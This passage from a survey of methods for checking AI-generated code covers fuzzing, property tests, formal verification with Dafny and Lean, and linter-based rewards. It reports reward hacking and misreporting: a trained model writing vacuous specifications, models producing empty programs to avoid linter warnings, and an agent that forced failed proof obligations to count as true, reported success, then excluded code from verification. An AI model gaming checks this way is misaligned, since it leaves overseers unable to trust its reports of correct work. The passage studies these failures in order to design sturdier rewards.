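Three earlier systems that Lyu and colleagues ran on the same libraries had false alarm rates between 94% and 99.7%. FuzzAgent did better mainly by inspecting the program's state when it crashed. Sheng and colleagues instead had an agent attack its own harness before fuzzing began, which blocked 44 crashes that the generated harnesses would have caused. A smaller trial, *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), had no false alarms but found only three distinct bugs.

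An agent that revises code after every failure needs a low false alarm rate, because each false alarm prompts it to change code that already works. Naziri and colleagues reduced the rate from 70% to 2% by having a second agent filter the failures and people read each candidate, so the 2% rate doesn't apply to a fully automatic loop.

### Using counterexamples to repair code

A shrunk input and the property it breaks compactly describe a bug. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions help models repair their own programs. One agent writes a program. A second agent writes properties from the problem description, discards any that contradict the example tests, and generates inputs. If the program breaks a property, the first agent receives the property, the wrong output and the shortest failing input (in tokens). The cycle runs up to five times before the program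 is evaluated on hidden tests.

On LiveCodeBench, this repair method raised the share of problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved from 63.1% to 75.5%, and the share that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved from 64.4% to 76.5%. Other repair methods with the same number of attempts reached at most 72.8% and 73.6%, respectively. Most of the gain therefore came from running the code and trying again, and about three points came from better feedback.

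To isolate the effect of the property, He and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which the model had one chance to repair each program that had failed a test. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, showing the expected and actual output raised the pass rate from 28.1% to 32.0%, while describing the same failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. On easy problems, using the shortest failing input improved the average pass rate by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

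One of their examples also shows correctness feedback improving style by accident. A model had written a long, tangled solution to a puzzle about flipping the characters of a string. When the solution violated the property that a cost must be finite on the input `0011`, the model replaced it with a much shorter program that worked. The feedback did not favour a short program, so the model could equally have patched the tangled one.

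### When the property is wrong

Generating more inputs doesn't help if the property itself is mistaken. Suppose a model wrongly treats touching intervals as separate. It writes the interval function with `<`, and for the same reason it writes `a[1] <= b[0]` in the test, where the correct property has `a[1] < b[0]`. The function then passes all four properties on every input. In the detection formula, *p* is now zero, so five million inputs are no more likely to reveal the bug than five. He et al. call this sharing of errors between code and tests a "cycle of self-deception".

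A model may still get the property right when it gets the program wrong, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. On 34 hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 11 but wrote a valid property for 26. Discarding properties that contradicted the example tests raised the number of problems with a valid property to 30. For the interval function, that filter would work only if one of the examples contained touching intervals.

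The opposite mistake, a property that is too strict, leads to false alarms. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether a date library's `easter()` function always returned a Sunday. It didn't, so the researchers reported a bug. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the function can return dates in the older Julian calendar. In another case, the agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, but its maintainer had already said that it wasn't supposed to. Both properties were reasonable guesses from the names, but the code alone could not show what the maintainers intended.

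### A C compiler tested against GCC

A reference program avoids much of this guesswork, because its developers have already decided what the right behaviour is. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used one in an unusually large experiment, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000.

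For most of the project, the agents worked from existing test suites, each choosing a different failing test. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is effectively a single enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini's solution used GCC as the reference. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the new compiler. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let different agents find and fix different bugs at the same time. The script checked only whether the kernel worked and did not compare the two compilers' machine code, because correct compilers often translate the same file differently.

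The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It relied on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off.

The new compiler also had bugs that the tests had missed. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes the random program generators Csmith and YARPGen, reports that it mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Csmith compares the behaviour of programs built by different compilers, while YARPGen predicts what each program should print. These rates are high, but such bugs are not peculiar to compilers written by AI. When Yang, Chen and colleagues first used Csmith, in *Finding and Understanding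 Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

Regehr shrank each YARPGen failure to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair. After 11 repairs, neither tool could find another mistranslation in an overnight run of about 200,000 programs. By the detection formula, a run of that length would have had a 95% chance of finding a mistranslation if the compiler still mistranslated one in 67,000 of the programs that Csmith generates. That is a large improvement from 14 in 101, but it applies only to the parts of C that these tools use.

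The style of the compiler's own code did not improve as much. Carlini had tried to improve it by assigning one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design as a Rust programmer would. Carlini called the quality "reasonable" but nowhere near what an expert would write. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, found a competent textbook design but thought several choices served to pass tests rather than to build general abstractions. Regehr did not know whether the 11 repairs were good code and did not want to find out. These are individual opinions about one project, and nobody measured the code's style before and after. But GCC could help the agents only with what the compiler did, not with problems such as duplicate logic in its code.

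### Why no property separates versions A and B

Like ordinary tests, properties can't distinguish version A of the interval function from version B, because both return the same output for every valid input. That is also true of properties that relate several calls, such as the fourth one above. Comparing the versions with a reference program, or proving that a property holds for all inputs, can't distinguish them either.

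A tool can't tell the versions apart by their output, but it can use the record of which lines ran, which fuzzers already collect. After thousands of valid inputs, every line of version A will have run, while two lines in version B never run: the `return []` in the exception handler and the line that merges intervals in the redundant second loop. A coverage report would therefore locate two of B's faults.

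In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr recommends coverage tools for finding the dead code and excessive defensive code that models tend to write, but warns against just asking a model to improve coverage. An agent asked to do that could leave the handler in version B and add a test that passes `None` so that the handler runs. Coverage also doesn't reveal the unused variable `count`, because its line runs every time, or vague names like `tmp` and `res2`.

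## Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows. A type checker also covers every input, but a specification in logic can describe far more than types usually do. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that verified software has stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand. Language models can now write many of these proofs.

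### A contract for the interval function

A function's *contract* states its precondition and postcondition in logic. Here is one for the interval function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
datatype Interval = Interval(start: real, end: real)

predicate Valid(s: seq<Interval>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i].start <= s[i].end
}
predicate Separate(s: seq<Interval>) {
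  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i].end < s[j].start
}
predicate Covers(s: seq<Interval>, p: real) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i].start <= p <= s[i].end
}

method MergeIntervals(input: seq<Interval>)
  returns (merged: seq<Interval>)
  requires Valid(input)
  ensures Valid(merged) && Separate(merged)
  ensures forall p: real :: Covers(merged, p) <==> Covers(input, p)
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that no interval ends before it starts. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions. They restate the first two properties from the Hypothesis test, that the output is sorted and disjoint and that it covers the same points as the input.

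A verifier can't follow a loop through every possible number of steps. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Suppose `sorted` contains the input intervals in order of start, and `i` counts how many the loop has processed. The main invariant is:

```dafny
invariant forall p: real ::
  Covers(merged, p) <==> Covers(sorted[..i], p)
```

In words, the merged intervals cover the same points as the first `i` input intervals. The verifier turns this into three *proof obligations*, which are logical statements it has to prove:

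- **Entry:** The invariant is true at the start, when `i` is 0 and `merged` is empty, because neither side covers any point.
- **Preservation:** If the invariant is true and some intervals remain, it is still true after one more pass.
- **Exit:** When no intervals remain, the invariant implies the postcondition about coverage.

This is a proof by induction on the number of passes through the loop. Other proof obligations are that the loop eventually stops and that the program never reads past the end of a list.

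Dafny sends the obligations to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver proves an obligation by showing that no values violate it. It may also stop without an answer, since no algorithm can decide every such formula. Verus, a verifier for Rust, works similarly.

Lean is a *proof assistant*. A person or an agent writes the proof, with help from automated tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean, where the claim that the program is correct becomes a theorem to prove.

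### What a failed proof reports

Suppose an agent again writes `<` instead of `<=` in the interval function. If the loop also has the invariant `Separate(merged)`, Dafny reports an error like this at that line:

```text
merge.dfy(28,14): Error: this invariant could not be proved to be
maintained by the loop
```

A failed Lean proof leaves a *goal*, the statement that the agent still has to prove:

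```text
h : lastEnd ≤ start
⊢ lastEnd < start
```

The line marked `h` is what the proof can assume when the function adds a new interval, and the line marked `⊢` is what the proof must establish. The goal is false when the two numbers are equal, so the case that fails is touching intervals.

But a proof can also fail when the code is correct. Extending the last merged interval is safe only if the next interval doesn't start before it. Sorting guarantees this, but inside the loop the verifier can use only what the invariants state about `merged`. Without an invariant about the order of starts, Dafny gives the same error for the coverage invariant, even though the function works. An agent that took this for a bug might change correct code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes instructions for an agent to classify each failure before acting on it, for example as a real bug, a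 missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the prover.

### How well models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested nine models on writing programs with proofs from formal specifications. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. The models wrote the programs easily but found the proofs harder.

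Scores were much lower when models also had to write the specification. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,389 harder problems and requires the program and specification to describe exactly the same behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of an older, simpler benchmark but none of these problems, even with four attempts at each.

Later results are much better. *P³* (2026) tested agents on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks also included in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of the tasks as an ordinary agent and 72.0% when it planned the program and proof together. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters retested CLEVER, a Lean benchmark in which a model writes the specification, program and proofs.

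| Benchmark | What the model writes | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof annotations | 68% (2024) | 89% (2025) |
| VERINA | Program and proof | 25.4%, nine models combined (2025) | 72.0%, one model (2026) |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proofs | 1 of 161 (2025) | 59 of 161 (2026) |
| VeriContest | Proof | 13.95% (May 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |

The experiments also differed. The earlier figure is GPT-5.5's score on VeriContest, a set of Rust programming-contest problems, with a single attempt at a Verus proof. In Serbanuta and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Lean proofs and could submit each one up to 40 times, with feedback after every failure. It proved all 1,007 problems correct, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem.

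To make a fairer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues returned to Verus and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs were public, so the model may have seen some of them. But nobody had published Lean proofs of these problems, so memory can't explain the main result in the same way. Both the checker's feedback and the use of a stronger model seem to have mattered.

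Whole repositories are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on writing the code and proofs for 43 multi-module projects, with 90 minutes for each. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The missing proofs often depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not found. Nearly all completed projects had shared lemmas, which are intermediate results that several proofs could use. Well-structured proofs therefore helped agents finish, although the checker doesn't score structure.

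### Verified systems

Agents have also verified substantial systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that people wrote for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One bug meant that after a write failed halfway, the file's contents could later change back.

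The work took considerable human effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's prompts contained about three times as much text as their long paper. They found that agents were good at completing proofs but poor at introducing abstractions. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications about the raw contents of disk blocks, which became too complicated to use. The researchers had to make the agents write specifications about files and directories instead.

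For *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) had agents write the program as well as the proof. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine that generates machine code as it runs, a common source of security holes in browsers. In four weeks, agents produced about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, proving that no input can crash the engine, but not that it computes the right answers. Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, 68 of which were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" But on the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agent was not using a standard method for reasoning about memory, and one prompt then changed the approach.

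Philipp's agents wrote about 75,900 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. For one encryption scheme, Philipp spent about six hours supervising them, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. After allowing for other work, Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but this estimate rests on a single comparison. Most of the software is proven free of run-time errors, but only selected parts are proven functionally correct.

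### Proof success as a reward

A verifier can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. An early system, *Re:Form* (2025), rewarded a model for writing specifications that compiled and agreed with existing Dafny code. The model learned to write specifications so weak that almost any code would satisfy them. *Re:Form* therefore added a reward for stronger specifications.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fixing the specification in advance. They also gave credit for partial proofs, because the model can't learn from a pass-or-fail score when every attempt fails. The credit is a weighted average of the fraction of each kind of proof obligation that the model has proved. When the model writes both the program and the proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks, such as array bounds, have weight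 0.5.

Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety checks, and an attempt proves everything except one postcondition. Its score is

(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/4) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A complete proof scores 1 point plus a bonus of 2. Changing the specification deducts one point and removes the bonus. Assuming what the proof was meant to establish deducts three points, so cheating always scores worse than an honest failure.

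This reward raised the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks for which the model wrote a verified program from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the share reached only 71.0%. The benefit extended to ordinary code. When the model also had to fix real issues in Python projects, the share of patches that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

The penalties address a problem that occurs in practice. Philipp's agent once bypassed failed proof obligations with a command that makes the prover treat them as true, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from verification. Some code legitimately needs to be excluded, so Philipp relied on human review instead of banning exclusions.

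### A proof is only as good as its statement

Even a valid proof can establish the wrong property. Any output satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`, and if no input meets the precondition, any postcondition is trivially true.

Real mistakes are less obvious. Philipp's agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. Every proof passed because no specification covered the order. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered late in their project that their theorem about crash recovery was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, which left nothing to recover. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

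Careful human authors make such mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in the reference specifications for 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions, such as "merge overlapping intervals". A solver that compares two formal statements can't determine which one a person meant.

### Testing the specification

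Researchers can still detect many bad specifications automatically. Zeng and colleagues ask the verifier to prove that any output the specification allows is the output the program returns. For a function that returns the larger of `a` and `b`, the postcondition `max >= a` fails this check because it also allows wrong answers. Only 43% of the specifications in DafnyBench passed, although that benchmark was not designed to have complete specifications.

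Like property-based testing, this test misses mistakes that the program and the specification share. It also rejects specifications that are meant to allow several answers, such as one that asks for any shortest route between two places. Zeng and colleagues therefore also translate the specification back into English so that a user can confirm it.

CLEVER instead requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a human-written one. Sosso and colleagues point out that this requirement rejects other reasonable readings of the problem. It can also accept two specifications that are equivalent only because no program can satisfy either.

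Another approach is to see whether a specification rejects wrong answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, run a program to get correct outputs, alter them, and count how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. For the input `[[1, 3], [2, 6]]`, the interval function should return `[[1, 6]]`. This table shows how four wrong outputs fare with and without the coverage condition:

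| Wrong output | Without coverage condition | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | Accepted | Rejected |
| `[[1, 3]]` | Accepted | Rejected |
| `[[1, 7]]` | Accepted | Rejected |
| `[[1, 3], [2, 6]]` | Rejected | Rejected |

The weaker contract scores 0.25 and the full one scores 1. Huang and colleagues use this score as a reward for specifications that have already passed the verifier, so training favours those that rule out more wrong behaviour. But the score depends on which wrong outputs the test includes, and it treats the program's current behaviour as correct.

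*MutDafny* (2025) changes the program instead of its output. If a changed program, or *mutant*, still verifies, the specification may be too weak. On average, 82% of mutants failed verification. Of 284 survivors examined, 77 pointed to five real weaknesses, while 157 behaved exactly like the original program, so their survival did not indicate a weak specification.

Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors in the benchmark that human reviewers had missed, though they can't identify a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behaviour.

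### Will cheap proofs make verification common?

Optimists argue that verification was rare because it took so much effort, and that it now takes far less. Ebner's proof is about 75 times as long as the code, which would be too much for people to write but is feasible for agents. Bursuc and colleagues imagine future compilers that verify programs as a final step and try to repair any faults. Verification could also save people from reviewing code line by line. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) reports that formal specifications let an agent develop compiler optimisations largely on its own, without human audits of the code.

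The main objection is that someone still has to decide what to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues started with specifications that experts had already reviewed, and they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where they must write specifications from scratch. Some requirements may never fit into a contract. Philipp notes that no proof obligation expresses whether a user interface is smooth or looks acceptable.

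Keeping proofs up to date also takes work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of their project, because one change could affect many files. A business application whose requirements change every week would face this problem constantly.

Verification will therefore probably spread first in compilers, cryptography, operating systems and similar software, where failures are expensive and requirements are fairly stable. Even if proofs take little effort, web developers have much less reason to verify a whole application, though they might still verify a few critical functions, such as those that control access to accounts.

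### Why a proof accepts both versions

A proof guarantees the behaviour specified in the contract, provided its assumptions hold. But the interval contract covers only inputs and outputs, so versions A and B could both satisfy it if we translated them into a language with a verifier. A verifier could prove that version B's exception handler never runs on valid input, but including code that never runs doesn't violate the contract.

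Version B would be harder to prove correct, because its redundant second loop needs its own invariants. This gives an agent some reason to prefer version A, but code that is easy to prove correct isn't always good code. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one that met the same specification. *P³* notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with a program that takes exponential time.

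Proof annotations can make code easier to read. Huang and colleagues point out that developers read specifications to understand what code does. The coverage invariant also explains why the loop in the interval function works, and the verifier checks it against the code, as a type checker does with type annotations. But the annotations can easily take up more space than the function. In Dafny, invariants sit among the lines of the program, so a long proof can hide a simple algorithm. Lean proofs can be kept separate from the code, but may be unpleasant to read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents replaced short, general proof commands with long, specialised ones because the computer could check the specialised ones faster.

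*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that people no longer need to inspect either the implementation or its proof. If so, the style of verified code would matter less, but only where the specification covers everything people care about. Style would also still matter if someone had to change the code later. Philipp found the agents' verified code reviewable but "not always clean". Although all the proofs had passed, the code for one encryption scheme duplicated logic for different settings, and some comments did not match the code.

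## Linters and the part of style they can check

Tests, properties and proofs check what a program does, so versions A and B of the interval function both pass. A linter checks the source code itself. It also runs quickly, takes little compute, produces the same result every time and identifies the faulty line, which makes it the obvious candidate for an automatic check on style.

### How linters and formatters work

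A linter first parses the program into a tree, as a compiler does. The line `count = len(tmp)` from version B becomes something like this:

```text
Assign
  target: Name "count"
  value:  Call
            function: Name "len"
            argument: Name "tmp"
```

The linter then goes through the tree and applies its rules, each of which is a small program. The unused-variable rule lists every name a function assigns and every name it reads, and reports those it assigns but never reads. The catch-all rule looks for an `except` branch that catches every ordinary error and doesn't raise the error again. Each report gives the location in the file, the name of the rule and a short message.

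A formatter also parses the code, but it then reprints the whole program in its own layout, so the author has nothing to fix. Black, a popular formatter for Python, deliberately offers few choices. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 25 configuration options for Black and 153 for Pylint in *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*. Because a formatter works on any code that parses, developers can run it on a model's output and don't need to teach the model good layout. Black would leave both versions of the interval function unchanged.

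### What Pylint reports on version B

If version B is alone in a file called `intervals.py`, Pylint's standard rules produce four messages:

```text
intervals.py:1:0: C0114: Missing module docstring
  (missing-module-docstring)
intervals.py:1:0: C0116: Missing function or method docstring
  (missing-function-docstring)
intervals.py:18:11: W0718: Catching too general exception Exception
  (broad-exception-caught)
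intervals.py:4:8: W0612: Unused variable 'count' (unused-variable)
```

The last two messages identify real faults. Version A, in its own file, gets only the first message, which is about the file rather than the function.

Pylint also gives each file a score:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other messages) / statements

Version A has one message and seven statements, so it scores 8.6. Version B has four messages and 17 statements, so it scores 7.6. This automatic check therefore gives the better version a higher score, though not by much.

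Pylint does not flag the redundant second loop. Its duplicate-code rule looks for matching lines in different files, and the two loops are in the same file and use different variable names. Pylint also accepts the names `process`, `data`, `tmp` and `res`, because its naming rule checks only their form, and they are in lower case, as Python's conventions require. A project can give Pylint a list of banned names, but if `tmp` is banned, a model can still use `tmp_list`.

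### What the standard rules cover

Yang and colleagues categorized the 1,551 rules of five Python tools: Black, Pylint, the linters Ruff and Flake8, and the type checker mypy.

| Category | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 726 | Empty a list with `clear()` rather than `del` |
| Style convention | 383 | Don't name a variable `l`, `O` or `I` |
| Wrong use of objects | 291 | A variable is used before its definition |
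| Wrong syntax | 91 | A `return` appears outside a function |
| Contradictory logic | 60 | A condition requires something and its opposite |

The rules in the last three rows, more than a quarter of the total, are mainly about correctness. The style conventions mostly concern whitespace, the form of names, and comments. Some of the best-practice rules address structure, but usually by counting. For instance, Pylint's `too-many-arguments` reports a function that takes more than a set number of arguments, whether or not it needs them all.

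Of the 651 popular projects in the study that used Pylint, 35% had turned off `too-many-arguments`, 36% had turned off a rule against classes with too few public methods, and 30% had turned off the naming rule. A model trained to satisfy Pylint's default settings would therefore learn some conventions that about a third of these projects have rejected.

Linters are rarely too slow to use in training. Across 1,000 projects, Ruff took at most about a second per project, even with all its rules turned on. Pylint took up to 14 minutes on its default settings, but a model in training usually produces one short program at a time, which is much less code to check than a whole project.

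### Linter reports as feedback

A linter's messages can go straight into a model's next prompt. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) did this with Bandit, a linter that looks for security weaknesses in Python. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, added Pylint to cover style. GPT-4o wrote programs for 470 tasks, and the system then improved each program in up to ten rounds:

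1. Bandit and Pylint examine the current program.
2. The system inserts the description of each selected issue next to the code it concerns.
3. The model returns a revised program.
4. The system runs the tests and both linters on the revision, and keeps it if its score is at least as good as before.

The score is minus the total weight of the remaining issues. A severe security problem weighs 30 and a Pylint message weighs 3. A program that fails any test scores minus infinity, so it can never replace one that passes. When the model received all the issues at once, the results were as follows:

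| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a convention message, such as a badly formed name | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| With a warning, such as a catch-all handler | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| With a refactoring message, such as too many arguments | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| With an error message, such as a failed import | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Passing all tests | 38.2% | 47.8% |

The model fixed style problems much more easily than errors. It was best at mechanical repairs, resolving 89% of missing function docstrings and every unused import. Showing it one issue at a time worked less well and left convention messages in 32.6% of programs, probably because ten rounds were too few. Revisions also introduced new faults, including 131 catch-all handlers and 189 syntax errors.

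The test gate offered limited protection. When the old and new programs both failed the tests, the system kept the one with the lower total weight of issues, so a revision could be kept for removing warnings without making any progress on the task. This could affect more than half of the programs, which still failed at the end.

One of Blyth and colleagues' examples shows the danger. Bandit flagged a database query that pasted a table's name into the text of an SQL command, which can let an attacker insert commands. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the usual remedy. But the database was SQLite, which doesn't accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new query always fails. The function then catches the error, prints it and returns nothing. Blyth and colleagues counted the issue as resolved.

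### Linter results as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a linter can score every attempt, including those with identical test results. But the easiest way to avoid warnings is to write very little code. In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for code without detected weaknesses, and it learned to produce empty programs or bare comments.

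Their method, REAL, therefore adds tests to the reward:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if an analyser finds no problem and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, the analyser is based on mypy and looks for missing type annotations, mismatched types, unreachable code and similar faults. Yao and colleagues trained models of several sizes on programming problems with each part of the reward and with both. The table shows the share of held-out problems on which the code passed all the tests, and the share on which the analyser found no fault:

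| Reward | 0.5B model: tests | 0.5B model: quality | 7B model: tests | 7B model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The second row is direct evidence that test rewards do little to improve style. Both models solved more problems, but their code was no cleaner by this measure. In the third row, the small model's code had almost no linter violations but almost never worked. The larger model's correctness fell much less, perhaps because it could already solve most of the problems and had less to gain from giving up on them.

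Combining the rewards worked well for both models, but "quality" here is defined narrowly. Code fails if a single annotation is missing, so much of the improvement may come from learning to write annotations. With annotations added, version B passes mypy and would earn the same reward as version A.

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a broader measure. Their library combines Pylint, mypy, Bandit and other tools with rules of their own, including one against overly broad exception handlers. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If *W* is the total weight, then

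quality = 1 / (1 + *W*)

and the full reward is

0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

Quality falls steeply with the first few findings. A correct program with one finding of medium severity, which weighs 2.5, has a quality of 0.29 and a reward of 0.64. A stub that fails every test but has no findings gets 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, so the formula can reward a failed attempt more than a correct but slightly untidy solution. If the quality points depended on passing all the tests, the stub would get only 0.2.

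The two larger models avoided this problem. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.88 on quality when trained with the quality reward, up from 0.77 without it, and its correctness rose from 0.57 to 0.69. Llama 3.2 3B improved a little on quality, and its correctness stayed about the same. But the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, improved on quality while its correctness fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

Ouyang and colleagues tried the simplest linter reward, a program's Pylint score divided by ten, provided that the program could be parsed. They wanted to know whether this could replace running tests, so they measured only correctness. On HumanEval's 164 problems, three of their four models solved one, four and six more than before training, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved five fewer. These changes are small, but all four models still wrote working programs. Pylint's score may help with correctness because it counts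 likely errors, such as undefined names, five times as heavily as style faults.

Rewarding code merely for parsing was riskier. It barely changed two models' scores but cut DiffuCoder's from 65.2% to 49.4%. Qwen2.5-Coder also did worse with the Pylint reward when it trained on hard problems than on easy ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, a program that looks clean is more likely to be wrong.

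### Removing the warning but not the fault

A test gate stops a model from writing empty programs, but it doesn't stop a model from writing a working program that satisfies the linter in a superficial way. Consider three small changes to version B:

- Rename `count` to `_count`. Pylint treats a leading underscore as a sign that the author means not to use the variable.
- Replace `except Exception` with `except (TypeError, ValueError)`. The handler is no longer a catch-all, but a missing entry in the list causes a `TypeError`, so the calendar still shows a free day.
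- Add the docstring `"""Process the data."""`.

The function still passes every test, and Pylint's only remaining message is the one about the file. With one message and 17 statements, it scores 9.4, while version A scores 8.6. The redundant loop now raises the score because Pylint divides its penalty for messages by the number of statements, so a reward based on this score would favour the worse program.

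An agent can also turn the warning off. In Python, the comment `# pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught` does this for one line. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) explains the equivalents for Java code in SonarQube. The comment `//NOSONAR` hides every warning on a line, while an annotation on a class hides one kind of warning throughout the class, including in code added later.

Some suppressions are legitimate, because linters raise false alarms. In Blyth and colleagues' experiment, the second most common message left at the end was that Pylint couldn't import a library, often perhaps only because the library wasn't installed on the machine running Pylint. *CodeCureAgent* therefore uses one agent to judge whether a warning is justified and another to fix it or suppress it, preferably with a comment that applies to a single line. Developers can also count new suppressions automatically, as they can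 with a type checker's escape hatches. But that count would miss the three changes to version B, which aren't suppressions.

### Were the gains measured independently?

Since a model can satisfy a linter without improving the code, a fall in that linter's warnings is weak evidence of better style. Blyth and colleagues measured quality with Bandit and Pylint, the same tools that had guided the revisions. Yao and colleagues measured it with the analyser that had supplied the reward. Both results show that models can learn to satisfy a tool, but they don't show whether a programmer would find the code easier to work with. In Kadam's comparison at equal computing budgets, a feedback loop with an analyser beat simple best-of-n sampling only on the analyser's own counts, which is a reason to doubt that a programmer would.

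Measuring the result with another linter would only partly help. Yang and colleagues found that 44% of the rules in the five tools appear in at least two of them, so a model that has learned Pylint's rules will also do better on many of Ruff's.

Robeyns and Aitchison have the best evidence, because they also had people judge the code. Expert reviewers compared pairs of solutions from two versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, one trained with the quality reward and one without it. The solutions were unlabelled and in random order. Reviewers preferred those from the version trained with the reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one pair, that version's solution had simpler error handling than the other solution, included type hints and omitted an unused import. Its code was also shorter on average.

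The automatic reward improved style, but the evidence comes from one small model and short, self-contained problems. The reviewers chose the snippet that looked better and did not have to modify it. Type hints and docstrings are easy to notice, so they may have influenced the choice more than structure did. The model trained with the quality reward also wrote correct code more often, which may have helped it in the comparison.

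### Rules for a single project

Standard rules can't cover a project's own conventions, but most linters let developers add rules. Many teams state their conventions only as prose in an instruction file for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 58 cases in which such a file contained rules that linters or formatters normally enforce. One Google project's file included instructions to indent by two spaces and keep lines under 80 characters. An agent may overlook these rules, but a formatter applies them every time.

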